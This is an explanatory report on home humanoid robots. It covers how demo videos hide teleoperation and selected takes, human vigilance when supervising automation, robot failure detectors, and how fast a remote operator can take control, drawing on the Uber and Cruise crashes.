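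Figure has given more support for its label by publishing test rules. In September 2026 it reported tests in 30 homes that were new to its robot. For each task, engineers used one fixed version of the trained network in all 30 homes, so they could not tune it to each home. If a person had to intervene for safety, Figure stopped the attempt and counted it as a failure. Pretraining the network on video of humans raised the success rate from 9 to 56 percent, with the rest of the training and the evaluation unchanged.

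These rules guard against much of the hidden help described above. A fixed script would be nearly useless in an unfamiliar home. Counting every attempt in the success rate prevents the company from presenting only its best take, and the safety rule prevents a rescue from counting as a success. The rules support Figure's claim about these tests, but they don't by themselves support its claims about other videos. A clip of one successful attempt would look the same whether the robot succeeded 9 or 56 percent of the time.

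### The case for showing a steered robot

Teleoperated footage is arguably an honest demonstration of hardware. If a person can steer NEO's fingers to pick up a coin, the joints, tendons and motors must be capable of it, and any later failure with the same coin would probably be a software problem. Testing the body and the policy separately is ordinary engineering, and a company that waited for a finished policy would have little to show investors or customers in the meantime.

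1X makes a strong version of this argument, saying that its new hands remove the hardware limit and "make data the only barrier to capabilities". Figure's results partly support the emphasis on data, because changing only the pretraining raised success roughly sixfold. But the improved robot still failed 44 percent of the time in unfamiliar homes, and buyers will care more about those failures than about their cause.

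The best-known defence of Optimus came from a Tesla supporter rather than the company. Fortune (2024) reported that Omar Qazi, an influencer with ties to Musk, challenged critics to build a robot and "make it walk through a crowded event without hurting anyone". Walking among guests was an achievement, particularly if AI controlled the walking. But employees were overseeing many of the interactions, so they deserve part of any credit for the absence of injuries.

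The argument also depends on disclosure. Jeremy Judkins, who makes videos about Tesla, complained that the company gave no hint at the event that people were controlling the robots. DroneXL called 1X "radically transparent" by comparison. That seems fair for the Wall Street Journal test, but viewers of the hand clips had to look elsewhere to find out what they were seeing.

### What a clean ten minutes proves

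Suppose a company shows a robot tidying a kitchen for ten minutes without an intervention, meaning that nobody takes control, physically helps the robot or stops it. If interventions occur at random at an average rate of *λ* per hour, we can find the chance of seeing none in *t* hours by dividing the run into *n* short slices. Each slice has a chance of about *λt*/*n* of containing an intervention, so the chance that none contains one is about (1 − *λt*/*n*)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−*λt*).

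At three interventions an hour, a ten-minute run has *λt* = 3 × 1/6 = 0.5, so the chance that the robot finishes without help is e^(−0.5), or about 61 percent. The robot will therefore look self-sufficient in most ten-minute demonstrations, even if nobody selects the footage. If the company films five runs and publishes the best, the chance of having a run without interventions to show is much higher.

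| Average interventions per hour | Chance that one ten-minute run is clean | Chance that at least one of five runs is clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | Over 99% |
| 3 | 61% | 99% |
| 6 | 37% | 90% |
| 12 | 14% | 52% |
| 18 | 5% | 23% |

The bottom row shows what a single run without interventions can rule out. By the same reasoning as for the pan of hot oil, ten minutes without an intervention put the 95 percent upper limit on the rate at about 18 an hour. It would take three hours without an intervention to support a rate below one an hour, and 24 hours to support a rate below one per eight-hour shift.

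Real interventions probably don't occur at a constant rate. They may cluster around hard tasks, such as loading a dishwasher, and become rare during easy ones, such as wiping a table. This makes a clean run even easier to find. A robot that needs no help during easy work and six interventions an hour during hard work still averages three an hour if it spends equal time on each. A ten-minute run that falls at random into one kind of work or the other has a 68 percent chance of being clean, and a company can raise that to 100 percent by filming only the easy work.

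A robot may also do very little work in ten minutes. At the pace of the Journal's test, that would be enough time for two small dishwasher loads. The Next Web's *Home robots already walk* (2026) similarly argued that polished clips like those from July don't show that NEO can repeat a chore in a messy room. It asked 1X to show the robot doing an ordinary chore from start to finish on its own.

### What a useful label would include

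A viewer needs the number of attempts, including those the company discarded, and the number of interventions per hour of operation. The company should count both remote takeovers and physical help, such as moving a cup into reach, as interventions. Otherwise it could lower the reported rate by sending someone into the room to help. It should also count safety interventions separately from help with the task, as Gao and colleagues recommend.

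The label should also list anyone who could have intervened, even if nobody did, because "autonomous" may describe a robot alone in a locked room or one with an engineer watching every movement, ready to stop it. Viewers should also know whether the robot had practised in that kitchen, whether staff had arranged the objects, and whether anyone unfamiliar with the robot was nearby.

All this could fit in a caption. A company might write, for example, "This is the fourth of 11 attempts, in a kitchen new to the robot. Software controlled the whole body. One attendant held a wireless stop and used it twice in three hours of filming. Staff put the dishes back between attempts." Viewers could then judge how impressive the robot was.

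### The rescues that viewers don't see

Hiding the person also hides how often the robot had to be stopped or rescued. If an attendant halts an arm just before it hits someone, the company learns about the danger, but the public sees only the successful takes and may reasonably think no such moments occurred. Stern was in the room, so she saw NEO nearly topple, but an edited clip of the same chore could have begun after the dishwasher was closed.

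Success rates can also hide safety interventions. Under Figure's rule, an attempt fails if a person intervenes for safety or if the robot just doesn't finish the task. The 56 percent success rate therefore doesn't show whether the other 44 percent were mostly harmless mistakes or included many attempts that a person had to stop to prevent harm. Someone deciding whether to let the robot near a child would learn more from a separate count of safety interventions per hour.

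Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* warns that polished footage can make trade shows, laboratories and factories look alike, although they need very different safety measures. As of its third generation, the company's robot Digit had only one safety function, a remote emergency stop. Agility later added an onboard safety controller and a handheld control for the customer's staff, but videos of the earlier and later versions moving a tote could look much the same.

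The difference becomes obvious in longer use. NEO runs for about four hours on a charge. In that time, a robot that averages three rescues an hour would need about 12, and the chance of it needing none is roughly six in a million. Musk told the crowd in Burbank that Optimus would be able to babysit their children. To judge that claim, a parent would need to know how many times Tesla's staff had to step in that evening.

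## How trouble is noticed: watching people and robots that ask for help

A remote operator may see on a video feed that a robot is in trouble, or the robot's software may detect the problem and raise an alarm. According to *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026), some people who supervise delivery robots and similar fleets watch camera feeds continuously, and others respond to alerts.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

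During the Second World War, British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

In Mackworth's Clock Test, people watched a pointer step around a dial for two hours and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then declined more slowly, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Psychologists later found the same pattern in many other tasks and call it the vigilance decrement. At least half of the eventual loss typically comes in the first 15 minutes.

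People also miss signals at the start of a watch. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, shows results from three laboratories that presented about 30 signals an hour. Participants detected roughly 67 to 85 percent of the signals at first, and between just over 50 percent and about 75 percent by the end. A robot operator may wait days for a real hazard, and people detect signals less reliably when the signals are rarer or could appear anywhere on the display.

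Supervising automation produces a similar decline. In *Boring but Demanding*, Mishler and Chen had 117 people watch a 45-minute video of partly automated driving and respond whenever an oncoming vehicle crossed the centre line. Over time, the participants detected fewer of these hazards and responded more slowly. Rice Magazine reports that in another simulator study, by researchers at Rice and Texas Tech, drivers caught at best about 88 percent of hazards even in the first ten minutes. Their ability to react fell by up to 21 percent after 40 minutes, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019).

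Waiting itself seems to make supervisors slower to react. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, asked 12 people to supervise a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes. They had to judge a change in the flight settings every 8 to 92 seconds, and they reacted more slowly after longer waits. They didn't respond in about 10 percent of the trials. The sample was small, but the task was far busier than watching a competent robot fold laundry.

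Psychologists still disagree about the cause. The observer may become less able to tell a signal from the background, become more reluctant to report a doubtful one, or stop looking. The difference matters for a robot company because a reluctant operator might respond sooner if the company never penalised unnecessary stops, but that policy would not help an operator who is looking at a phone.

Some remedies work whatever causes the decline in attention. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed it, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Mishler and Chen found that occasional general-knowledge questions also helped, more than questions about the road did. A company that relies on people to watch its robots should therefore schedule breaks and have a second person take over during them.

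### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car that had been driving itself for about 19 minutes killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The operator was behind the wheel, with a brake pedal and a direct view of the road, so she was better placed to intervene than any remote operator.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), says that 5.6 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 45 mph and its sensors detected the woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The software tracked her but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The operator, who was looking down towards her phone, looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

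The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It ruled out fatigue, impairment and lack of experience as factors, and described the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. It also blamed Uber for overseeing its operators poorly and doing too little about this known tendency. Fortune (2019) reported that the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash.

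The car's own alarm also came too late to help. The software detected an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive, and alerted the operator about a second later, according to *Blind Spot*. That left her roughly 0.2 seconds to react. Uber's design relied on her to brake in an emergency, and the company had switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking.

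The crash was partly Uber's fault, because the company had given its operator a job that people do badly and had removed the equipment that might have compensated. A home robot moves far more slowly than a car, so its operator has more time to look up, but a child can reach a hot pan in a couple of seconds.

### What the video leaves out

Even an alert operator can react only to what appears on the screen. Gao and colleagues point out that an image can show an object's shape while leaving its mass, friction and the state of the robot's grip uncertain. A person carrying a pan would feel it start to slip before an operator could see it move. The robot's arm can also block the camera's view of the object it is reaching for. Force sensors could supply some of the missing information, but on-screen readings would give the operator something else to watch.

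Sound would be especially valuable. The National Academies' review found that people generally detect sounds more reliably than visual signals, that their detection of sounds holds up better over a long watch, and that using both kinds of signal together works better than using either alone. One likely reason is that people can hear a sound wherever they are looking. Tau has chosen to keep its robots' microphones off, which removes the kind of signal best suited to a tired operator.

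People outside the camera's view are harder to deal with. Zhou and colleagues built a test interface that shows three views for each robot, from its head, its gripper and the ceiling. The ceiling view could show a child approaching from behind, but few households would accept a ceiling camera.

Anyone in the room with the robot has much more information than a remote operator. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) studied people's reactions to robot errors outside the laboratory and found that people reacted to 97.67 percent of the errors. The average reaction took 18.81 seconds, although the times varied so widely that a few very slow ones probably raised the average. For 58 percent of the errors, someone volunteered information about what was wrong. A remote operator without audio would miss those comments.

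These were robot errors in general, and people presumably react faster to a pan tipping towards a child. But an adult in the same home may take many seconds to decide that odd behaviour is a fault.

### ThriftyDAgger and the attention budget

Alternatively, the robot can request help, so the operator does not have to watch it constantly. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) introduced an influential early method for training robots with occasional human corrections. The robot hands over control when its situation is unfamiliar or likely to end in failure.

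To measure unfamiliarity, or novelty, the researchers train several policies on different random samples of the same human demonstrations. The policies output similar actions in familiar situations but diverge in unfamiliar ones, where the demonstrations give them little guidance. For example, novelty is low if all of them move the gripper about a centimetre to the left, and high if some move it left and others right. The researchers calculate novelty as the variance of each component of the action across the policies, averaged over the components.

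A robot can also get stuck in a familiar situation, such as when a ring catches on the peg it should slide over. A separate network therefore estimates *Q*, the discounted probability that the robot will reach its goal from its current state and action, and the method defines risk as 1 − *Q*. During training, the target for *Q* is 1 at the goal and, everywhere else, the network's estimate for the next step multiplied by a discount factor below 1. Repeated training spreads the value of success backwards through the recorded attempts, so states from which the robot seldom succeeds end up with a low *Q* and a high risk.

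The thresholds are set by a budget for human attention, *α*. With *α* = 0.01, the robot requests help when either novelty or risk is higher than in 99 percent of its past states. In a simulated test with this budget, novelty triggered a handover in 1.15 percent of steps and risk in 0.79 percent. The operator keeps control until the policy's proposed action is close to the operator's own and risk has fallen below its median. This stricter condition for returning control prevents it from switching back and forth between the robot and the operator.

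Ten people tried the method by supervising three simulated robots that threaded rings over pegs. They played a card-matching game while no robot needed help. In another condition, they had no game and watched all three robots continuously, deciding for themselves when to step in.

| Method | Who decides when to intervene | Interventions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
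| HG-DAgger | Person watching | 10.6 | 5.1 | No game |
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

With ThriftyDAgger, participants completed 80 percent more tasks than when they watched continuously, and also played a game. The two older methods that let the robot decide when to ask for help did no better than continuous watching, and one of them, SafeDAgger, did worse, so letting the robot ask helps only if it asks at the right moments.

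The study measured completed tasks, and a simulated robot waiting for help endangers nobody. The budget is also a weak basis for safety because it sets how often the robot asks for help, not how much danger is acceptable. If 3 percent of a robot's states are hazardous, a 1 percent budget will miss many of them even if the estimates rank every state perfectly. Hoque and colleagues suggest that the budget could be much lower at night, when fewer operators are available. That is sensible for training, but a robot working in a home would then ask for help less often at night even though the home was no safer.

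### Failure detectors for newer policies

Since 2025, researchers have built failure detectors for large learned policies known as vision-language-action models. SAFE is trained on successful and failed attempts, and it detects failure from the policy's internal activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to an action. FAIL-Detect measures how far an attempt departs from successful ones. FIPER combines a measure of unusual observations with one of uncertainty about the next action.

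*Progress Probes $P^2$* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared these detectors with a new one that estimates from the policy's activations how much of the task remains. If a chore normally takes 60 seconds, about half should remain after 30. If the detector estimates that 80 percent remains, the robot is 30 percentage points behind. The detector raises an alarm when this gap exceeds its threshold. The paper also tested Robometer, a separate model that judges progress from video.

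The simulated test used 600 attempts, half of them failures. The catch rates below apply when each detector wrongly flags 5 percent of the successful attempts.

| Detector | Failures caught by halfway | Failures caught by the end | Average time of first alarm, as share of the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, version with memory of earlier steps | 37% | 72% | 53% |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 34% | 72% | 56% |
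| Progress Probe | 19% | 64% | 60% |
| SAFE, version without memory | 8% | 77% | 75% |

The version of SAFE that catches the most failures by the end of a run is also the slowest to catch them. An alarm at the end is useful for fixing the problem but may be too late to prevent harm, particularly since the operator needs time to take control.

Some detectors do worse on new tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured the chance that a detector scores a failed attempt as worse than a successful one, where guessing would give 50 percent. The activation-based version of FAIL-Detect fell from 90 percent on familiar tasks to 63 percent on unfamiliar ones, while Progress Probe stayed at about 90. This drop is a serious weakness for detectors that measure novelty, because almost everything in a customer's home may be new to the robot.

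On a real robot arm, Progress Probe's score for telling failed moments from normal ones ranged from 92 percent for moving an open bag of sweets to 26 percent for pouring coffee beans. The coffee score is worse than guessing. Beans can spill even when the robot's actions look normal, and a few spilled beans take up little of the image. But the results are noisy, with only 20 attempts per task, and the coffee score rose to 84 percent when the researchers trained the probe on other tasks.

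None of these figures shows how long before a failure the alarm comes. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, came closer to measuring this by marking when the robot first clearly went wrong in each simulated attempt. At their detector's most accurate setting, the average alarm time was earlier than the average start of failure. This is encouraging, but the averages don't show that each alarm came before its own failure. The detector was also much weaker on OpenVLA, one of the three policies they tested, where it scored 50 to 61 percent at telling failed attempts from successful ones.

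Ma and colleagues found that the robot commonly failed by repeating an ineffective action, stalling, or making large movements that achieved nothing. They define failure as a lack of progress, so their definition doesn't cover a robot that makes progress dangerously, such as by carrying hot oil smoothly over a child's head.

### Four false alarms for every real one

Even a much better detector would produce mostly false alarms if failures were rare. Suppose it catches 95 percent of failures and wrongly flags 2 percent of clean episodes, and that 1 episode in 200 fails. Out of 20,000 episodes, 100 would fail. The detector would catch 95 of these and wrongly flag 398 of the 19,900 clean episodes. The operator would receive 493 alarms, of which about 19 percent would be real.

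If a robot failed in 100 of 20,000 episodes, a detector with the simulated test's 72 percent catch rate and 5 percent false-alarm rate would raise 72 real alarms and 995 false ones, so only about 7 percent would be real. That share falls as the robot becomes more reliable. If the better detector monitored a robot that failed once in 2,000 episodes, only about 2 percent of its alarms would be real.

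A company can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector then misses more failures. The company can also add a second detector for other kinds of failure. Sentinel, for example, has one detector for erratic motion and another for lack of progress. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which proposes Sentinel, warns that these two categories may not cover every failure and that combining detectors can increase false alarms. Two detectors that each flag 5 percent of clean episodes could together flag up to 10 percent.

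A false alarm does little harm if the operator can dismiss it in three seconds and the robot can wait safely, so a 19 percent hit rate may be workable for one robot. With a fleet, false alarms can also delay the operator's response to real ones. The larger worry is that the operator gets used to dismissing alarms. Observers in vigilance experiments often become more reluctant to report a signal as they learn how rare signals are, and an operator who has just dismissed 20 alarms may well dismiss the next one too quickly.

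### Mistakes that raise no alarm

A person watching can recognise a hazard the robot wasn't trained to detect, such as a frightened child or a dog asleep behind it, but is likely to miss hazards that are brief, silent or off camera, or that appear after an hour in which nothing has happened. Boredom doesn't affect software, which can detect a stall or a repeated failed grasp at any hour. But the detectors described here look for unfamiliar situations and failing tasks, so they can miss a danger that arises while the task is going well.

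The worst cases are confident mistakes, in which the robot does something dangerous while its measures of novelty and risk stay low. Suppose the kitchen robot sets the pan of hot oil on the counter with the handle over the edge, within the child's reach. If the demonstrations included no children and the demonstrators didn't care where the handle pointed, all the policies may output the same movement. The risk estimate is low because the pan has reached its goal, and the progress estimate is on schedule. On video, the operator sees the robot finish the chore as it did the previous 50 times.

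Using both routes catches fewer hazards than multiplying their miss rates would predict. With independent misses, an operator who misses 12 percent of hazards and a detector that misses 28 percent would both miss about 3 percent. But both can miss a hazard in the same ordinary-looking scene, and an operator who expects an alarm has less reason to keep watching. A protective stop from a safety scanner would not depend on either of them, but it would not move the handle.

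## How long a remote person needs to take control

After noticing trouble, the operator still has to work out what is happening, choose what to do and get a command to the robot, which then needs time to stop. How long this takes depends largely on whether the operator only has to stop the robot or also has to steer it.

### The time budget

The time from the appearance of a hazard to the end of the dangerous motion is the sum of six parts:

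*T* = noticing + video delay + understanding + deciding + command delay + stopping time

Noticing ends when the operator's attention turns to the hazard. This may take a fraction of a second for someone looking at the right part of the screen, but it has no upper limit for someone who isn't. Video delay is the time between an event and its appearance on the screen. Understanding means recognising what is in the scene and what is about to happen, for example that the small shape in the doorway is a child walking towards the pan. Deciding means choosing a response. Command delay runs from the operator's button press or hand movement until the robot's controller acts on it. Stopping time runs from then until the motion ends.

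Engineers can measure the delays in the link to within a few milliseconds, but the time a person takes to respond is much harder to measure. In the Tempe crash, the Uber operator, who was at the wheel, began to steer about a second after she looked up, which gives one rough figure. A remote operator looking into an unfamiliar kitchen through a robot's head camera will probably need longer.

Stopping the robot takes one button press, so it involves only these six parts. Taking full control also requires a handover, in which the operator puts on a headset or picks up the controls, lines up with the robot's current position and waits for the software to change modes. The operator then has to move the robot to a safe state.

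### Video and command delay

Robotaxi companies have published the most figures on delay, partly under political pressure. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, gives average one-way delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds between the cars and their remote staff. Waymo puts its median at about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for staff abroad. Motional's delay is 300 milliseconds from the car to the person and 80 in the other direction, presumably because video contains far more data than a command. May Mobility's worst case is 500 milliseconds.

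A remotely operated machine takes time to respond after a command arrives. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) describes field tests of a remotely driven car on a 5G network, in which the car's steering lagged the operator's by an average of 306 milliseconds. After subtracting the delays they could measure directly, the researchers attributed about 270 milliseconds to the car's own controller and steering mechanism, so a faster network would have helped very little.

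The delay between the operator's movement and the robot's varies more among humanoids. *ExtremControl* (2026) reports 54 to 64 milliseconds, including 46 for the joints to catch up with their targets. *Teleopit* (2026) reports 50 to 150 milliseconds over Wi-Fi. *MIRROR* (2026), which follows the operator with a camera, reports about 170 milliseconds in one control mode and 250 in another, compared with about 340 and 373 for two older camera-based systems. These are laboratory systems, so a company operating across a city or an ocean would have to add its network delay.

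Teleoperation software usually smooths the operator's hand movements to remove tremor, which delays the output. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) found that some filter settings needed less than a hundredth of a millisecond of computing time but delayed some motions by more than 200 milliseconds. A company that measured only computing time would miss almost all of this delay, so the paper recommends timing the robot's actual motion.

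Delay is a bigger problem for steering than for stopping, because someone who is steering has to see the result of each movement before correcting it. *Cybernetic Android Avatar "Yui"* (2026) measured the delay on a lifelike robot that copies a remote person's gestures. It compared recordings of the operator and the robot raising and lowering their left arms for 50 seconds, and took the delay to be the time shift that best aligned the two. The robot's arm lagged by 0.87 seconds, and the video took another 0.45 seconds to come back, so an operator who lifts an arm sees the robot do the same about 1.3 seconds later. According to *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, such accumulated delay makes operators misjudge the robot's state and overcorrect.

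The senator's report cites research suggesting that even a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla lets its remote staff drive at up to 10 mph, and a car at that speed travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. The report found no comparable threshold for remote assistance. There may be no single threshold, because an assistant advising a parked car can respond slowly without causing harm.

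### In control before understanding the scene

Research on drivers taking over from partly automated cars shows that having hold of the controls is separate from understanding the situation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) gives the ISO definition of takeover time as the time from the car's request until manual driving starts. The review also cites findings that the time drivers need to get physically ready varies little between scenarios. If so, the difference between an easy takeover and a hard one probably comes mostly from the thinking required.

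*Improving Take-over Situation by Active Communication* (Sester, Vollrath and Cheng, 2021) cites eye-tracking evidence that drivers need additional time to see everything relevant around them after the official takeover has ended. Seeing everything relevant is harder for drivers who were typing or watching a video beforehand. *When Context Dominates* (2026) likewise describes drivers who turn to other tasks as less aware of the road and slower to respond.

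A remote operator starts with a worse view than these drivers and can't feel the machine move. The driving results therefore suggest that a company may stop timing too early when it measures "time to take control". For example, an operator may be steering the kitchen robot's arms before realising there is a second child behind it.

A remote person can also misjudge a situation without being slow. US crash investigators found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. The senator's report raises the possibility that a delayed picture contributed, but an assistant can also misread a current one.

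### A takeover in HELP

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HELP*, describe a takeover in a current multi-robot system. At the Shanghai AI Laboratory, two people supervise twelve robots that practise laboratory chores, such as putting a beaker in a refrigerator. A floor operator walks among the robots. A teleoperator stays in one place with a VR headset and takes over whichever robot needs help. A takeover goes as follows:

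1. The floor operator sees a robot going wrong and presses a key on a portable Bluetooth keyboard. A trained model can also trigger the takeover.
2. The robot's computer discards the movements still in its queue. Without this step, the robot would carry on with a plan that someone had just rejected.
3. The robot waits in a standby state, while the system notifies the teleoperator and sends that robot's camera feed to the headset.
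4. Once the stream of motion data from the headset has synchronised with the robot, control passes to the teleoperator.

This order suits the time available. The floor operator, who can see the robot directly, makes the urgent decision with a single key press, and the robot drops its old plan before the remote person is ready. The remote person then does the slower, more skilled work. Zhai and colleagues write that training a good teleoperator often takes weeks or even months, so it makes sense to have someone else walk around and reset test tubes. A home robot without a floor operator has nobody on site to make the fast first decision.

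After one or two rounds of training on the human corrections from these takeovers and the useful parts of the robots' own attempts, success rose from 20 to 80 percent on the refrigerator task and from 35 to 95 percent on moving test tubes. Refrigerator tasks completed per hour rose from 10 to 42. These results are weak evidence about emergency response, because the robots could wait on a laboratory bench and the policy would have learned much the same from a two-second handover as from a twenty-second one.

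HELP also takes the unusual step of letting the robot's own policy fill in when a poor connection drops a few of the teleoperator's commands, using movements that fit the commands before and after the gap. If the interruption lasts too long, the robot holds its pose until the teleoperator is back in control. Filling the gaps makes demonstrations smoother, but it is less attractive near a person. The teleoperator may have taken over to stop the policy from doing something harmful, and filling a gap briefly puts the policy back in control of the arm.

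### Twenty handovers with a bolting robot

Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues (2025), in *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations*, timed how long an operator needed to take control of a robot arm that tightens the bolt on a clamp joining two pipes. In 20 trials, the researchers staged a failure of the powered bolt driver, and the operator tightened the bolt through the arm with a haptic device, a stylus that pushes back when the robot touches something. The operator needed 3 to 10 seconds between stopping the robot and gaining effective control of it.

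The operator spent part of this time turning the stylus until its orientation matched the robot tool's. The robot copies the stylus, so a mismatch at the moment of connection could make the arm jump. The controller also rejects any target too far from the arm's current position. Such checks make a handover safer but slower. Pagliara and colleagues note that automatic alignment would cut the time further, but would add hardware and another thing that could fail.

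Conditions were close to ideal, with the same experienced operator doing every trial over a wired local network with very little delay. Timing began once the robot had stopped, so it excluded the time taken to notice the fault and decide to intervene. Even for this operator, 20 trials are too few to show how often slow handovers happen. By the same calculation as for the pan of hot oil, up to about 14 percent of handovers could take longer than the slowest one observed.

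The operator tightened the bolt in 19 of the 20 trials. In the other trial, the arm collided with itself and the operator didn't notice, although the interface showed the arm's full posture. An operator focused on the tip of the tool can easily miss the elbow, which in a home may be next to a person.

Finishing the job can take far longer than gaining control. Pagliara and colleagues cite a study of fully remote bolting at the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment, where the median time per bolt was 163 to 240 seconds, depending on the operator's experience. Individual delays, mostly caused by small misalignments, ranged from 12 seconds to more than ten minutes, which is acceptable when nobody is standing next to the pipe.

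### The Cruise crash

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi also hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's remote assistants worked in Arizona, and none of them was watching that car continuously.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, assembled a timeline from the investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

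| Time after the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The car hits the pedestrian, and its software misidentifies the crash as a side impact |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over with the pedestrian underneath |
| Within 5 s | Remote assistants connect to the car's video and audio |
| 5.8 s | The car's software detects wheel slip and begins to slow the car |
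| 8.8 s | The car stops for good |

The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second. Waymo's median delay for its US staff is three times as long, so the car would have been moving again before anyone in Arizona could have seen that it had stopped. An assistant who connected at five seconds would have had 0.8 seconds before the car began to slow by itself. If the assistant took a second to understand the scene and respond, a stop command would have arrived when the car was already slowing and might have shortened the dragging a little.

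Accounts differ on when the remote staff connected. One remote assistant recalled that the car "was already pulling over to the side", and Fortune (2024) also reported that it had begun to pull over before a three-second video of the crash reached the assistants' screens. But Luu's notes on the investigation record an internal message in which Cruise's chief operating officer said the whole movement took place before the staff connected. Koopman's version gives the staff more of a chance to intervene than the executive's does, but they were still too late.

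Koopman argues that the car should have needed permission from the remote staff before moving again. This is a much better use of remote staff than relying on them to intervene quickly. A stationary car could have waited ten seconds or a minute for an answer, giving them time to look at the side camera, which showed the pedestrian's legs. Waiting would have avoided the dragging, though the car was still not in a safe state, because the pedestrian was trapped and badly hurt.

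### Seven metres in five seconds

Suppose the kitchen robot is walking at 1.4 metres per second, an ordinary adult pace, when a child appears ahead of it. If the operator's stop takes effect five seconds later, the robot will have walked 7 metres, which is longer than most kitchens.

An operator who was looking at something else when an alarm sounded could plausibly take five seconds to respond. The table compares this operator with one who was already watching the robot. Both use a link with Waymo's median delay for staff abroad, and the other times are assumptions.

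| Part of the response | Called by an alarm | Already watching |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 1.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Video delay | 0.25 s | 0.25 s |
| Understanding | 1.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Deciding | 1.0 s | 0.5 s |
| Command delay | 0.25 s | 0.25 s |
| Stopping time | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Total | 5.0 s | 2.5 s |
| Distance at 1.4 m/s | 7.0 m | 3.5 m |

The distances are each about 35 centimetres too long because the robot slows down while it stops. They also leave out the child's movement. A child walking towards the robot at 1 metre per second would close another 5 metres in the slower case.

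Moving the operator from abroad to the United States would cut the round trip by 0.2 seconds and the robot's stopping distance by 28 centimetres, while removing one second of hesitation would cut that distance by 1.4 metres. So when the operator only has to stop the robot, and the network is working, network delay matters less than the senator's report implies. A company could gain more by giving its operators a clearer picture and permission to stop the robot without asking anyone.

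Slowing the robot down also works. To move no more than 1 metre during a five-second response, it would have to walk at 0.2 metres per second, and would take 25 seconds to cross a 5-metre kitchen. Many households might accept that when the robot is carrying hot oil, but probably not for every trip to the laundry basket.

### Slow and fast hazards

A remote person can take control in time to deal with many household problems. A robot whose path is blocked by a chair can wait several minutes with no harm beyond the delay. A running tap is more urgent. If it delivers 6 litres a minute and a blocked sink has room for another 12, the operator has two minutes before water reaches the floor. Even a slow handover of ten seconds leaves plenty of time, as long as somebody notices the tap.

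Some injuries happen faster than any remote operator can respond. A robot's hand moving at 1 metre per second reaches a person 30 centimetres away in 0.3 seconds. With Waymo's median US delay in each direction, sending the picture out and the command back also takes 0.3 seconds, so even an operator who could think instantly would be too late. A gripper closing on a finger may leave even less time, because the finger is already between its jaws.

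A remote person has slightly longer to react when a humanoid falls. If the robot is treated as a rigid body with all its mass at its centre of mass, tipping about its feet from rest, its lean at small angles is *θ*(*t*) = *θ*₀ cosh(*t*√(*g*/*l*)), where *θ*₀ is the initial lean, *g* is gravitational acceleration and *l* is the height of the centre of mass. With a centre of mass 0.9 metres up and an initial lean of 5 degrees, the robot would reach 45 degrees in about 0.9 seconds by this formula and hit the floor shortly afterwards. A real robot would try to catch itself, but it would have to rely on its own balance controller to do so.

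Gao and colleagues point out that the useful response time depends on the physical process, so one robot can plan slowly while correcting contact quickly. It makes sense to divide work between a person and a robot in the same way. Software and sensors on the robot have to handle the swinging arm, the pinch and the fall, while the remote person handles the blocked path and the tap.

The pan of hot oil falls between these groups. An operator has a few seconds if the child is on the far side of the room and almost none if the child is at the robot's feet. Slow hazards can also become fast ones, for example when the water from the tap reaches the floor and the robot walks into it.

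### Watching before the risky step begins

Companies can reasonably reply to these numbers that the operator need not start unprepared. The software can detect when the robot is about to lift a hot pan or climb stairs, and call an operator beforehand. The operator would then be looking at the right robot, with the headset on and the controls aligned, when the danger begins.

In the example above, this would cut the response from 5 seconds to 2.5 and save 3.5 metres. It could also remove most of the 3 to 10 seconds that the bolting operator needed to gain control. Short watches also suit people better than long ones, and somebody waiting for a known danger should recognise it sooner. But the video delay, command delay and stopping time remain and add up to a second here, so the swinging arm would still arrive first.

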